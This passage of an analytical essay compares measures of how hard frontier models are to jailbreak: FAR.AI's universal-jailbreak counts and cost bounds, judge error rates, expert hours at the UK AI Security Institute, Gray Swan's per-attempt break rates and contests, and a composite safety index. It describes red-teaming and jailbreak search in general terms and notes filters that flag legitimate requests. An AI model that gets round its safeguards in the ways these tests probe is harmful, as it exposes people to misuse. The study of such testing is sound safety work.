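These results don't suggest that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is weak, because a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true cost is. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded against them, so the share of such attacks that are universal is probably below 0.3%, compared with 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. This comparison is more reliable than the launch post's claim that the costs differ more than a hundredfold, which relies on the $14,200 figure.

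### How much the statistic changes the result

To check how far their estimate depends on its settings, Timm and colleagues changed one setting at a time and took each model's median cost over the five domains. With the standard settings, the median was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Varying the number of requests in the first test from 1 to 30 gave medians of $122 to $323 for Grok and $285 to $979 for Gemini. Dropping the first test raised the medians to $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini, but none of the changes altered the order of the models.

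Oddly, the estimated cost falls as the bar for a universal jailbreak rises from 60% to 90%, although any attack that passes a strict bar also passes a lenient one. The researchers explain that a stricter bar takes fewer requests to confirm. Their formula gives 142 requests at 60% and 25 at 90%. A real attacker who would accept a 60% success rate wouldn't pay extra to confirm it so precisely, so this part of the estimate reflects how many requests the statistical test requires more than how strong the safeguards are.

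The stable order is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the four models have the same lower bound under every setting, so only Grok and Gemini have finite costs to compare. Every setting also uses results from the same prepared attacks, so the analysis can't show the cost to a different kind of attacker.

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal twelvefold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Changing the statistic used to report attack cost has an effect of similar size. For Grok in the cyber domain, spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found is $24, the estimated cost of finding one jailbreak is $206, and the estimate for an attacker who skips the first test is $954. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, although the model and the attacks are the same.

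| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by finds, all domains | $58 | $278 | 4.8 times |
| Cost of finding one, chemical | $102 | $307 | 3.0 times |
| Cost of finding one, explosives | $164 | $316 | 1.9 times |
| Cost of finding one, cyber | $206 | $581 | 2.8 times |
| The same without the first test, cyber | $954 | $6,200 | 6.5 times |
| Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | 63 | 18 | 3.5 times fewer |
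| Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 1.7 times fewer |

Gemini leads in every row of the table, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.5. Its lead is smallest against the expert's attacks, so a customer who expects skilled attackers has less reason to prefer Gemini than the headline prices suggest.

The twelvefold rise in finds doesn't mean each find costs a twelfth as much. An attack that fails the first stage uses 8 requests in a domain, while one that reaches the end uses up to 104, so a pool of promising attacks costs more to test. The expert's time also costs money, and FAR.AI's headline prices cover only the random search.

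The expert seems to have made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already revealed. Across the ten domain-model combinations for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search was nearly as good as an expert at finding which domains are weak, and an evaluator can repeat it more easily.

### A judge that misses successes

FAR.AI's automated judge marked a response as a success only if it was helpful to the attacker, relevant to the request, and specific enough. Five of the group's testers checked 600 responses by hand. After rechecking the disagreements, they concluded that the judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes.

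With a 75% threshold, successes the judge misses are a bigger problem than successes it records by mistake. An attack that never works would need 54 false successes out of 72 to qualify, which is practically impossible. But by the correction formula for judge errors, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%. An attack that works on 90% would score about 69% and fail.

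In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would reach the threshold less than one time in ten. This could partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the full explanation, because the same test found ten for Grok 4.3. The calculation is also rough, because the researchers deliberately balanced the Grok and Gemini responses in their sample between those the judge had passed and those it had failed, and because the judge may miss fewer of the detailed answers that a very effective attack produces.

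Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models, since the judge missed similar shares of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). They couldn't test this for the strongest models, because none of the 200 responses they sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success by the final labels. For three of the four developers, they also checked the judge on older models rather than on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

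### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for a later one. Davies similarly compares developers, reporting that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others.

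The experts presumably start with the attack that seems most promising, and they stop at their first success, so their time is close to an observed minimum for one skilled team. It also includes failed attempts, which makes it more useful than the time taken by the winning attack alone. Some requests need much less effort. The institute notes that models answer some malicious requests directly, so getting a harmful answer can take one message even when finding a universal jailbreak takes hours.

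A single time per model also depends heavily on chance. Suppose the experts have a constant chance of a breakthrough in each hour, as the attackers in the Swedish intrusion experiments did during their standard phase. A single result of 7 hours then gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 2 to 280 hours. The second model's mean could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1,600 times the first model's. If two models were equally hard to break, one would still take at least ten times as long as the other in 18% of comparisons, so the gap between 30 minutes and five hours could well be luck. But besides the times, the experts know that a public attack broke the first model and that they had to invent a new one for the second.

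Davies says his team has responded to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks. If the team had better attacks when it tested the second model, the fortyfold rise in hours understates how much the safeguards improved.

The institute also compared robustness with general ability, using results from a public contest. It measured robustness by the average success rate of a selected set of attacks, and scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in that rate. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them. Because the comparison uses an average over attacks, it doesn't show whether more capable models have a higher or lower minimum attack cost.

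More recent tests by the institute are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour. In the week of 29 June 2026, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 prepared attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

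Results for the next model were similar. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July and again found nothing.

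These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI changed its safeguards between the tests and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. But they show that even when prepared attacks take a lot of effort, this is weak evidence of how much effort a skilled team would need. For a well-defended model, the institute's figure in hours is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker needs, while FAR.AI's count better represents someone who recombines methods that are already public.

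Developers also publish how much effort they put into searching for attacks. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to Forkast. At a dollar an hour, that would cost over $700,000, about fifty times FAR.AI's lower bound. To calculate the cost per successful jailbreak, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still work.

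### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models than the leaderboard. The company tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that a model breaks within one attempt, the smallest possible budget. It has results for 54 models, including these three from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
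|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures measure the risk from an attacker who tries once. The risk from an attacker who keeps trying also depends on why attempts succeed. If each attempt on Astra has the same independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts at one chemical request will succeed at least once 76% of the time. If Neon's 5.7% comes from a few requests on which its safeguards always fail, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request will still succeed only 5.7% of the time. Neon would then be far more robust against a persistent attacker, although a single attempt is about four times as likely to succeed against it. If the causes were swapped, 100 attempts would break Neon almost every time and Astra only 1.4% of the time.

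Some developers report more of the curve in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, by giving the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These three points show roughly whether chance alone explains the successful attacks. If it does, a success rate of 2% after one attempt would rise to 18% after 10 and 87% after 100.

Even 100 attempts can be too few to reveal a change in ranking. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B fell behind Qwen2.5-7B only after about 1,000 answers per request, so success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would have ranked the two models wrongly for an attacker with thousands of tries. Both are small open models, and an attacker using a closed model might lose their account long before the thousandth try.

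Gray Swan also runs public contests, in which participants' performance varies. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, or once every 36 messages on average. The rate ranged from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra (about 330 messages per break) to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (about 9 messages per break).

Only 1,179 of the participants, or 26%, ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The mean is therefore a poor description of the typical participant, who never succeeded. At the average rate, someone who sent 100 messages would have had only a 6% chance of failing every time, so luck alone can't explain why three quarters of the participants failed, unless most of them gave up very early. The contest would reassure a developer worried about amateurs, but one worried about experts should look only at the results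 of the successful quarter.

An earlier contest on AI agents shows how far an average can be from the worst case. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports about one policy violation in every 25 chats, yet attackers succeeded against every agent and every policy. It also reports that 15 to 50% of attacks worked on other models. If that held generally, an attacker could develop attacks on a weak model and use them on a strong one, so the effort needed to attack the strong model would depend partly on how hard the weak one is to attack.

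FAR.AI's results are a counterexample. The two searches produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and none of them was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The contest counted single violations by agents, and these violations are much easier to reproduce than a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain.

### A composite index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. One of the index's five tests checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common attack techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly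 everyone condemns.

For someone choosing a model for a product, this score is a reasonable summary, and it counts refusals of harmless requests, a drawback of safeguards that the other measures leave out. As a measure of robustness, it has the usual weakness of an average, which is that different results can produce the same score. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 99% of harmless ones scores 93%. A model that refuses 99% and answers 81% gets the same score, although it lets through a tenth as many harmful requests. The score also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to turn a refusal into an answer.

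The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place, and open models without safety filters. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it also means that a low score for an open model reflects both how its developer trained it and how they released it.

### Judging a model by one jailbreak

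The American government applied a much stricter standard in June 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, three days after Anthropic released the model on 9 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

F5's *Adversarial Tales* reports that Anthropic complied with the recall but disagreed with it. The company argued that one narrow, non-universal jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because every deployed model is open to such jailbreaks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the statistical point is sound, because a test that every model fails can't rank them. Two weeks after the model's return, FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks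 included 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Anthropic's model in any domain, including cyber.

The government's position is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a rating, because the average cost of finding a new jailbreak doesn't matter until the developer blocks the known one. Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate programming requests.

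How urgently a jailbreak needs a response depends on what it lets an attacker do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a severity scale for this purpose, which grades each jailbreak separately. The grades can help a developer and a government agree on how to treat a particular jailbreak, but they don't measure how many others the model has or what those would cost to find.
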